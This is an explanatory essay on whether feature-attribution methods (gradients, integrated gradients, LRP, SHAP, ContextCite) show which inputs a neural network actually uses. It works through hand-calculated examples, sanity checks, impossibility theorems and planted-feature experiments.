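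The test can also be applied to several correlated inputs together. One example had 1,000 rows and five inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring inputs, and the target was 0.02·(X1 + X2 + X3) plus noise. Testing X1, X2 and X3 as a group gave a p-value of 0.003. Testing them one at a time gave p-values of 0.840, 0.045 and 0.064 with the holdout randomization test, and 0.132, 0.791 and 0.180 with LOCO. The exact values mean little because this is a single simulated dataset, but the single-input tests were clearly poor at detecting inputs that partly stand in for each other.

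Refitting measures what information the data contain, not which inputs the original model uses. A new network can replace a missing input with a correlated one, and it can use an input that the original network did not. The examples below show what each kind of test would find with plenty of data, apart from occasional false positives.

| Network f | Target and inputs | Tested input | Does f use it? | Does the fixed-network test detect it? | Does refitting detect it? |
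|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Y = X1 + noise, X2 independent | X1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x1 | Y = X1 + noise, X2 equal to X1 | X1 | Yes | No | No |
| ½x1 + ½x2 | Y = X1, X2 a noisy copy of X1 | X2 | Yes | No | No |
| x1 | Y = X1 + X2, independent inputs | X2 | No | No | Yes |

Benchmarks that remove inputs and retrain the model have the same limitation.

A refitting test suits a biologist looking for informative genes, but not an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's existing network uses gender. The test would give the auditor a false positive if the network ignores gender but gender would help to predict default, and a false negative if the network uses gender but the other entries on the form already reveal it.

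## Do gradient-based methods report what a network uses?

A holdout test only requires running the network. An analyst who also has the weights can use a single backward pass to calculate how the output responds to each input, even for a photograph with 50,000 pixel values. Many of the coloured maps that accompany image classifiers are made this way.

### Three calculations

The simplest score is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xi at the case x. It is the rate at which the output changes when input i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. This is close to the definition of use, but it covers only small changes around x.

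Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line. The analyst picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. The usual choice is all zeros, which for a photograph means a black image. The score is

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works back to the inputs. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, describe it as a series of linear approximations, one for each layer. The method treats the output as an amount of relevance and splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit i has the value ai and feeds unit j through the weight wij, the basic rule is

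Ri = Σj [ ai·wij / Σk ak·wkj ] · Rj.

Variants of the rule include LRP-ε, which adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-αβ, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that LRP-ε equals the gradient times the input in networks that replace negative sums with zero and add no constants.

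### A network worked by hand

Suppose a network has three inputs and four hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) 
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) 
h3 = max(0, x3) 
h4 = max(0, x3) 
f = h1 − h2 + h3 − h4

The last two units always cancel, so the network does not use x3, even though it multiplies x3 by nonzero weights. The output is x1 + x2, limited to the range 0 to 1. At (1, 1, 1) the hidden units have the values 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the output is 1.

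Raising x1 slightly at this point raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, so the output stays at 1. The same goes for x2, and the gradient is zero for all three inputs.

For integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the sum x1 + x2 equals 2α along the line from the baseline to the input. The slope in x1 is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. Multiplying by x1 − 0 = 1 gives x1 a score of ½, and x2 gets the same score. The slope in x3 is zero along the whole line.

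With the basic LRP rule, the hidden units get relevances of 2, −1, 1 and −1. The 2 from h1 splits equally between x1 and x2. The split of the −1 from h2 depends on whether h2's bias, the constant in its formula, takes a share. If it does, the bias gets 1 and x1 and x2 get −1 each, so x1 and x2 end up with 0. If only the inputs share the −1, they get −½ each and end up with ½. In both cases, x3 gets 1 − 1 = 0.

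In its simplest setting, LRP-αβ ignores negative contributions. It then divides the output of 1 between h1 and h3 in the ratio 2 to 1, and each of the three inputs receives ⅓.

| Method | x1 (used) | x2 (used) | x3 (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, bias takes a share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
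| LRP, bias takes no share | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

In the last row, an unused input gets as much credit as the used ones. Deleting h3 and h4 would leave f unchanged but raise the scores of x1 and x2 in that row to ½, so the scores depend on the wiring as well as on the function. Trained networks rarely contain units that cancel exactly, but the example shows that LRP is not guaranteed to give unused inputs a score of zero.

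### What a score proves

If f does not depend on an input, its slope in that input is zero everywhere, so both the gradient and integrated gradients are exactly zero. Janzing and colleagues list this as a property of integrated gradients. So if either method gives an input a nonzero score, the network uses that input. Correlation can't give an unused input a nonzero score, though it can with Shapley values that use conditional fill-in, because the calculation here involves only f, x and the baseline. But a dense network uses nearly every input, so readers go by the size of the scores, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

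A score of zero proves much less, because an input that the network uses can also score zero. In the example, both used inputs have a gradient of zero because the output has already reached its maximum. Integrated gradients gives them credit with the baseline (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0, but not with (1, 0, 0), where it is already 1. The factor xi − x′i also gives a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, black pixels never get credit, even if the network recognises an animal by its black nose.

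The choice of baseline can also shift credit between inputs. Sarpong and Commey take f = x1·x2 at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input scores ½. From (1, 0), only x2 changes along the line to (1, 1), so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. Each result is a correct comparison with its baseline, but the model uses both inputs either way.

Integrated gradients also depends on how the function behaves between the baseline and the input x. For example, the functions x1·x2 and x1²·x2 agree on all four possible pairs of binary inputs. But at (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), x1 and x2 score ½ and ½ for the first function, and ⅔ and ⅓ for the second. The difference comes entirely from points such as (0.5, 0.5), which never occur as inputs. For a photograph with a black baseline, the points in between are darkened copies of the picture, and most of the darker ones are unlike anything in the training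 data.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a well-known success for LRP, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in those pictures than in pictures of cars, and they concluded that their classifier relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such highlighting shows what a network has learned or only that a watermark stands out.

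The study used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of a dataset. The first had a watermark, a pale, translucent logo, near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. The second had it on half of each, so it carried no information about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The third had no watermarks. For each version, the study trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with five random starting points on each of five divisions of the data.

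They then put every test picture through each network twice, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Deconvolution and Gradient SHAP. Deconvolution resembles the gradient but discards negative values in the backward pass. Gradient SHAP averages integrated gradients over several baselines, but they gave it only the zero baseline, which probably explains why its results are so close to those of integrated gradients. For comparison, they also used two maps that don't depend on the network, the output of an edge detector and the picture's own pixel values.

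The main measure is the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average absolute score of all pixels in the picture. A value of 1 means the watermark gets no special emphasis. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Trained on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained on half of each | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
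| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

In the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods' averages were between 0.99 and 1.24. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been linked to the class during training explained at most 3%. A watermark that moved around the picture gave similar results.

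The 3% comes from comparing only the two kinds of network that had seen watermarks in training. With the third kind included, training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation, mostly because the methods attributed the most importance to the watermark in networks trained without one. Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty may both contribute, but conclude that salience, or how much something stands out in a picture, matters far more than what the network has learned.

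They also repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value instead of the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the new networks were about as accurate. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the ratio.

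The formula for integrated gradients can explain much of this reversal. Reversing the scale while keeping zeros as the baseline changes the baseline from black to white. In a linear model, a bright pixel with the value 0.9 and the weight w scores 0.9w. On the reversed scale its value is 0.1 and its weight is −w, so it scores −0.1w, a ninth of the size, even though the model responds to the picture as before. LRP-ε behaves similarly to the extent that it approximates the gradient times the input. A map from these methods therefore partly shows how far each pixel is from the baseline.

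### Light and dark pictures

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They fed the networks hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. In one version, half of the animal pictures were darker and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. In another, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter was lighter. In the third, all pictures had the same distribution of lightness.

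The networks trained with lightness as a clue relied on it. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random picture from one class above a random picture from the other, was 96.8% when the clue held and 64.3% when lightness was balanced across the classes. Yet with four of the five methods, the share of credit given to the lightness channel depended mainly on the test picture. It was higher for brightened pictures and lower for darkened ones, whichever version the networks had trained on. Multiplying by the input would again produce this pattern, because brightening raises the values in the lightness channel and so moves them further from a zero baseline.

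Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, did better. It assigned extra relevance to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned lightness as a clue. The effect was small, and Deconvolution had no such advantage in the watermark experiment. With LRP-αβ in particular, the gap between bright and dark pictures was also somewhat wider for the networks that had learned the clue.

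### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

In interpreting their results, Clark and colleagues assume that much of the importance attributed to the watermark does not reflect the network's use of it. Their own accuracy figures cast some doubt on this. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling dogs from cats.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
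|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

All three test sets contain the same photographs, so any difference within a row must come from the watermark. The scores of the networks trained without watermarks fall from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the pictures in each class have one, and to 84.7 when most of the marked pictures are dogs. These networks must therefore respond to the watermark, which means they use the pixels it covers, by the definition of use. The further drop suggests that the watermark pushes their output towards "cat", even though it never appeared in training. Some of the credit in the last column of the attribution table may therefore be accurate.

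The other two rows support Clark and colleagues better. Networks trained with watermarks on half of each class barely change in accuracy, but those that learned the watermark as a clue lose 13 points when it no longer indicates the class. The integrated-gradients ratios for these two kinds of network are 1.72 and 1.89. If the score tracked how much the watermark affects the classification, the ratios should differ much more.

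But accuracy is a crude measure of response, because a network's output can change on every picture without changing which pictures it ranks higher. The ratio is also crude, because it uses absolute values. If half of the watermark's pixels score 1 and the other half −1, the ratio is high even though the contributions sum to zero.

To settle the matter, an analyst would measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark appears on a given picture. Clark and colleagues had the matching pairs of pictures but did not report these changes. If the outputs of the networks trained on half of each class hardly changed, a ratio of 1.7 would be hard to defend as a measure of the watermark's effect. If pictures and networks with larger changes also had higher ratios, the maps would at least partly reflect use. To judge whether a ratio is too high, the analyst would also need to know how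 much the output changes when other regions of the same size change.

Integrated gradients can measure the watermark's effect on the network's output if the baseline is the unmarked picture. Only the pixels that the watermark changes can then have nonzero scores, and those scores add up to the change in output. A simpler way to get that total is to run the network on both pictures and subtract one output from the other.

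A test that adds only the whole watermark could still miss one kind of use. A network that has learned to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it uses some of the watermark's pixels as suppressors. Its output might stay the same when the whole watermark appears but change when only half does, so the experiment should also include partial watermarks.

A map also can't show what the network has recognised in a region. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that when LRP highlights an eye, the eye may matter for its colour, its shape or both. Likewise, a highlighted area at the top of a cat picture could reflect the logo or the ear behind it. Achtibat and colleagues trace relevance through individual internal units, then switch off the units most responsible for an artifact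 to test how much a classification depends on that artifact. Because switching off units is an experiment on the network, it gives better evidence of reliance than the map does.

### Networks with random weights

An attribution that describes a network should change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the attribution maps before and after. They tested a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

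The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every layer on the way back, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked much like an edge detector's output. A map that stays the same when the network has lost everything it learned can't show which inputs the trained network uses.

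For integrated gradients and the gradient times the input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible in the absolute values. The outline remained, again, because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit always shows. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but its close relation to the gradient times the input suggests that LRP-ε would behave similarly. The watermark study also used absolute values, so it discarded the signs, which had depended most on the weights.

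In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The integrated gradients maps differed mostly in sign and still showed the digit clearly, so a reader could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

Two later papers qualify these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized, consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' result for signed scores.

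*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a map of any network may highlight it. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. For a trained network, both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. So guided backpropagation carries some information about the network, even though its maps of ordinary photographs barely change with the weights. Passing such a test is still weak evidence that a method shows what a network uses, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a new map for every network and easily pass the original version.

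Even plain gradients can be large in parts of an image that carry no information about the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used images with a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, and varied which half held the digit. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both halves, while those of networks trained to withstand small hostile changes to their inputs concentrated on the digit. When the digit was always in the same half, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks also concentrated on it. This suggests that a network that has to look for digits in both halves keeps responding to both, even though only one contains a digit. If so, the gradient correctly shows which pixels the network is locally using, but it is a mistake to read it as a map of the digit.

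### An impossibility theorem

Suppose a refused applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would change the output of the bank's model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients and SHAP can't be relied on to answer questions like this.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the baseline, which may be one point or a distribution. It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the score of each input depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal fill-in have both properties. Conditional fill-in is not linear in this sense when inputs correlate, since it gives X2 a nonzero score for f = x1.

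There are also two assumptions about the setting.

- The input can vary over an interval around its current value xj, from xj − δ to xj + δ, and some of the baseline lies outside that interval.
- The possible models include functions that follow any behaviour of interest inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the behaviour itself is made of straight pieces.

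Suppose an analyst must use only the scores to decide between any two behaviours of the output inside the interval, such as staying flat and rising. Let p be the analyst's lowest probability of being correct across all flat networks, and q the lowest across all rising networks. The theorem gives p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no decision rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

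An example with one input shows why. Suppose x = 0, the baseline is 1, and we want to know whether the network uses x when x changes by up to 0.2. Network A returns 0 up to x = 0.2 and then falls steadily to −1 at x = 1. Network B returns x up to 0.2 and then falls steadily back to 0 at x = 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at x = 0 minus the output at the baseline, so x scores 1 in network A and 0 in network B.

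| Network | Response near x = 0 | Score, f(0) − f(1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 |
| B | Output rises with x | 0 |

The network that doesn't respond near x gets the high score. We could give either network any score by choosing a different value at x = 1, without changing its behaviour near 0.

The theorem is consistent with the guarantee for unused inputs. Network A uses its input, since the output changes beyond 0.2, and the score of 1 proves this. But the score doesn't show whether the output responds close to x. Network B shows that a score of zero is no evidence against use, even at the case in question.

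For very small changes to the input, the plain gradient is enough to answer the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a proposition to this effect. How small the changes must be depends on the network, because a function can be flat at x and steep at x + 0.001.

An analyst may not need a guarantee for the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They consider a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time.

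They also trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each tested input, they moved the value up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. These tests favour local methods by design, since SHAP and integrated gradients compare x with inputs that may be far away, but many people who read the scores want to know about changes near x.

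The check took 20 runs of the network per input and gave a direct answer. When the question is specific enough, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of varying the input over the range that matters and recording the output.

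## Which experiments reveal whether an attribution found the inputs a model uses?

An analyst can test whether a model uses a single input, such as an applicant's income, by varying it over the range that matters. But a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and an analyst who turns to an attribution usually doesn't know which of them to vary. To trust the attribution, the analyst needs evidence that the method finds the right inputs in cases where the inputs the model uses are already known.

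### Agreement with human judgement

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) objects to the common practice of supporting a method by showing that its maps highlight what a person would look at, because a model and a person can reach the same answer in different ways. In the paper's example, a cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its X-rays and a general hospital does not. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so a network can learn to diagnose cancer from the timestamp. A correct map of this network would highlight the timestamp and look absurd to a radiologist, who would be satisfied by an incorrect map that highlighted the tumour.

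Agreement with people therefore counts against a method in the cases where an attribution is most needed. A method can also achieve that agreement without looking at the network, for instance by outlining the main object in every picture. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Its inventors presented it as an improvement because its maps are cleaner, but nobody has shown that a correct map should be clean.

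### Planting a feature that the network must use

Adding a watermark to every picture of one class and checking whether the map highlights it is an unreliable test, because the network may still recognise the class from the rest of the picture. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal, so a correct map need not highlight the background alone.

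They solve this by changing the labels as well as the pictures.

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the new labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original pictures predicts them.
2. Alter part of each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark whenever the new label is 1.
3. Train a network on the altered data and measure its accuracy on altered test pictures.

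With r = 0.5, a network that did not use the altered region would depend only on pixels that are independent of the label, so it would be right half the time. Any higher accuracy proves that the network uses the region. Luck is unlikely to explain a score of 130 out of 200 test pictures, because guessing does at least that well less than once in 10,000 attempts. The region has to include every place where an alteration could appear, because a network can also infer the label from a missing watermark.

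Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5. The image alterations were blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise and a watermark. For the 70 networks whose test accuracy exceeded 95%, they calculated the share of the total absolute attribution score that fell inside the altered region, which they expected to be close to 100%. A random attribution map would give the region a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers.

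None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. The methods often found a watermark that was present but missed the same region when the watermark's absence was the clue. Only SHAP's share for watermarks rose consistently as accuracy rose during training. SHAP also attributed more to larger watermarks than to smaller ones, a drawback because analysts most need help with artifacts they can't easily see.

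In another experiment, they varied r from 0.5 to 1. At r = 0.8, a network that ignored the alteration could be right at most 80% of the time. A Shapley calculation on accuracy would then attribute at least 1.5 − r = 70% of a perfect network's accuracy above chance to the altered region. This minimum share falls as r rises. For watermarks, SHAP followed the predicted decline, but the gradient did so only on pictures that carried a watermark. No method showed the trend for the other alterations.

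Expecting a share of 100% is too strict, however, because the procedure proves that the network uses the altered region, but not that it uses nothing else. For example, a network may compare a patch with the surrounding pixels to tell whether the patch is unusually bright. Those pixels are independent of the label and work as suppressors, so a correct description of the network would give them some credit. This could explain a share of 80%, but hardly one close to a random map's.

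### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, a set of weights with which a network combines the positions in a text. Many people read these weights as attributions. The researchers randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles predicted the label, and the network was right more than 97% of the time. Yet only 8.6% of its attention weight was on the articles, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

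In a second dataset, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the other half used one article chosen at random. Over 11 training runs with the informative articles in the second half, those articles received 12.0% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones received 12.6%. A likely reason is that this network mixes each word with its neighbours before it calculates attention. The weight on "beer" can therefore reflect information from the preceding "the", so the weights describe positions inside the network more than words in the review.

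Rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those words, did better. When all the articles were informative, almost every model selected them nearly as well as possible. When the articles in only one half were informative, the models still selected almost only articles, but one type of model often picked uninformative articles and left out informative ones. A rationale thus limits what the classifier can read, but it may contain words that the classifier ignores.

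### When nobody knows what to look for

In these tests, the experimenters knew where the planted feature was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions help someone who doesn't know where it is. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class.

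The researchers first confirmed by experiment what each network had learned. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. If more than 85% of the pictures switched, they called the network spurious. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class, they called it normal.

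They then compared maps using a visual similarity measure that gives identical pictures a score of 1 and two random pictures a score below 0.1. The ideal map for a spurious network highlights only the signal. These are the results for hand X-rays and the tag, with guided backpropagation in the last column.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
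| Spurious network, tagged pictures, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged pictures, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious with normal network, untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can find a tag when the analyst inspects tagged pictures. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps even resembled the ideal more closely (0.76) than the spurious network's did (0.71). The 2026 watermark study found a similar emphasis on marks that carried no information. Some of this attribution may be accurate, because a normal network's output may respond to the tag without the class changing, but it doesn't help an analyst tell a spurious network from a normal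 one. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the analyst knew about the blur.

The third row represents an analyst who never sees a tagged picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would give no warning. Their scores don't prove this. By their own rule of thumb, scores below 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ between the two networks. But two normal networks might differ just as much, and in practice the analyst has no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) also compares explanations of networks with and without a spurious signal, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown.

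To test what people do with the explanations, a study asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the spurious network was 4 without explanations. It was 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with a ranking of influential training pictures, or with TCAV, which measures a network's dependence on concepts that the user defines by examples. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among participants who had been warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating was 2 only for those with TCAV. But the warning also lowered the normal network's median rating from 4 to 3, both for participants with TCAV and for those without explanations, so some of the caution had nothing to do with what the network used.

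### Separating two inputs that go together

If the analyst suspects a particular input, an experiment on the network gives a more direct answer than an attribution map. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Suppose every patient with a fracture in the training data, and no other patient, was scanned with a portable scanner. Let x1 be 1 if the picture shows a fracture and x2 be 1 if the scanner is portable. A classifier that depends only on these two inputs and is right on all the training data must be one of four functions.

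| Classifier | No fracture, fixed scanner | Fracture, portable scanner | Fracture, fixed scanner | No fracture, portable scanner | Accuracy on the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| x1 OR x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The first two combinations occur in training and can't distinguish the classifiers. The last two identify each classifier if the analyst records the output for each combination separately. Accuracy across these two is less informative, because AND, OR and a classifier that guesses on unfamiliar combinations would all average 50%. The table also shows which inputs each classifier uses, so an attribution that gives the fracture any credit is wrong if the classifier is x2.

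Researchers can build a decorrelated test set without artificial images by collecting real cases of the missing combinations, such as fractures scanned on a fixed machine. But selecting patients by scanner also changes other traits that correlate with the scanner. If portable scanners mostly serve patients too ill to move, the new test set will contain healthier people with fractures. A network that uses signs of general illness would then lose accuracy even if it uses no trace of the scanner.

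The other way is to edit one input and hold the rest fixed, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags. If the output changes, the network uses the edited pixels, since nothing else is different. But it may be responding to a side effect of the edit, such as a sharp edge left by pasting in a scanner label. Pasting a blank patch of the same size provides a control. Adding the label to some pictures and removing it from others also helps. The watermark study redistributed its watermark across the same set of photographs, which gave it a decorrelated test set without changing the subjects.

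### Deleting the inputs with the highest scores

Often nobody has planted a feature for the attribution to find, and the network could depend on any of its inputs. The analyst can then use a deletion test, such as pixel flipping, to judge the attribution by the network's response. The analyst removes the inputs in order of their scores, runs the network after each removal, and records how quickly the output falls. An attribution counts as better if the output falls faster. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, calls deleting words the ground truth for validating attributions of language models, but lists the unnatural inputs left by the gaps as one of the method's weaknesses.

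Those grey gaps are one confounding factor, because they may lower the network's output whatever they covered. Redundancy has the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues give the example of f = x1 OR x2 when both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so whichever is removed first appears useless, although the function uses both.

Deletion tests also tend to favour methods that work by deletion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares methods that score the passages in a language model's prompt. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. With Qwen3 8B on a question-answering dataset, removing AttriBoT's top passage lowered the log-probability of the response by 92, while removing ContextCite's lowered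 it by 45. ContextCite was slightly ahead, with 0.87 against 0.85, on a test of how well the scores predict the effect of removing several passages. Each method therefore beat the other on the test that resembled its own procedure, but with Llama 3, ContextCite led on both tests.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2019) designed the ROAR benchmark (remove and retrain) to separate the accuracy a network loses because information is missing from the accuracy it loses because the altered pictures are unlike its training data. The analyst trains a network, ranks the pixels of every picture, removes the highest-ranked ones from the training and test data, and trains a new network from scratch. Because the new network is trained on pictures with missing pixels, such pictures are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall further than after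 removing random pixels. Bau Lab reports that many popular ranking methods did no better than random removal.

Retraining, like any refitting test, measures the information in the data, so that result doesn't show that those methods failed to find what the first network used. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a network uses only x1 when x2 would do equally well, the benchmark rejects the correct attribution.

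The gaps can also carry information. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the gap has the shape of a bird, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high even though the method found the right region.

### A passage in the prompt, or the model's memory

For a language model, the inputs are the parts of the prompt. Many systems search for documents relevant to a question and put passages from them into the prompt. Even when a passage contains the answer, the model may be relying on the same fact learned in training. Models usually sample their words at random, but the definition of use still applies if we treat the output as the probability of each possible answer.

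ContextCite is the standard method of testing which inputs a model uses by removing them. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, the method switches each sentence of the context on or off at random, measures how probable the original response is under each combination, and fits a linear model that sets most weights to zero. Each sentence's weight in that linear model is its score. Scoring inputs by the model's attention weights takes less compute, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that such scores were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

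When a model's memory and the passage agree, the model resembles x1 OR x2. Either source can supply the answer, so removing the passage changes little. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on one set of cybersecurity documents and withholding another. They then wrote prompts for 1,987 questions, each with three segments from either set, and applied four attribution methods before and after the extra training. The rankings changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The three methods based on the probability of the response mostly gave lower scores once the model had learned the material.

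Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But if the score is supposed to measure the model's use of the text, we should expect lower scores, because further training produces a different function that may depend less on the prompt. Any further training might also change the rankings, so a fair comparison would include a model trained further on unrelated documents.

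They also tried to infer from the scores whether each segment's content was already in the model's memory. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. An analyst therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or repeated something already in the model's memory.

### What removal does to a prompt

Removing text can also leave a question that makes no sense. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a model working out how long two people need for a 360-piece puzzle. With the full prompt, the model answered 1 in all five runs. Without the puzzle's size and the two people's speed, it answered 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The calculation depends on these numbers, but removing them changed only one answer in five, because a model with nothing to calculate gives a small number that happens to be right. Removing the instruction to convert the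 units changed all five answers.

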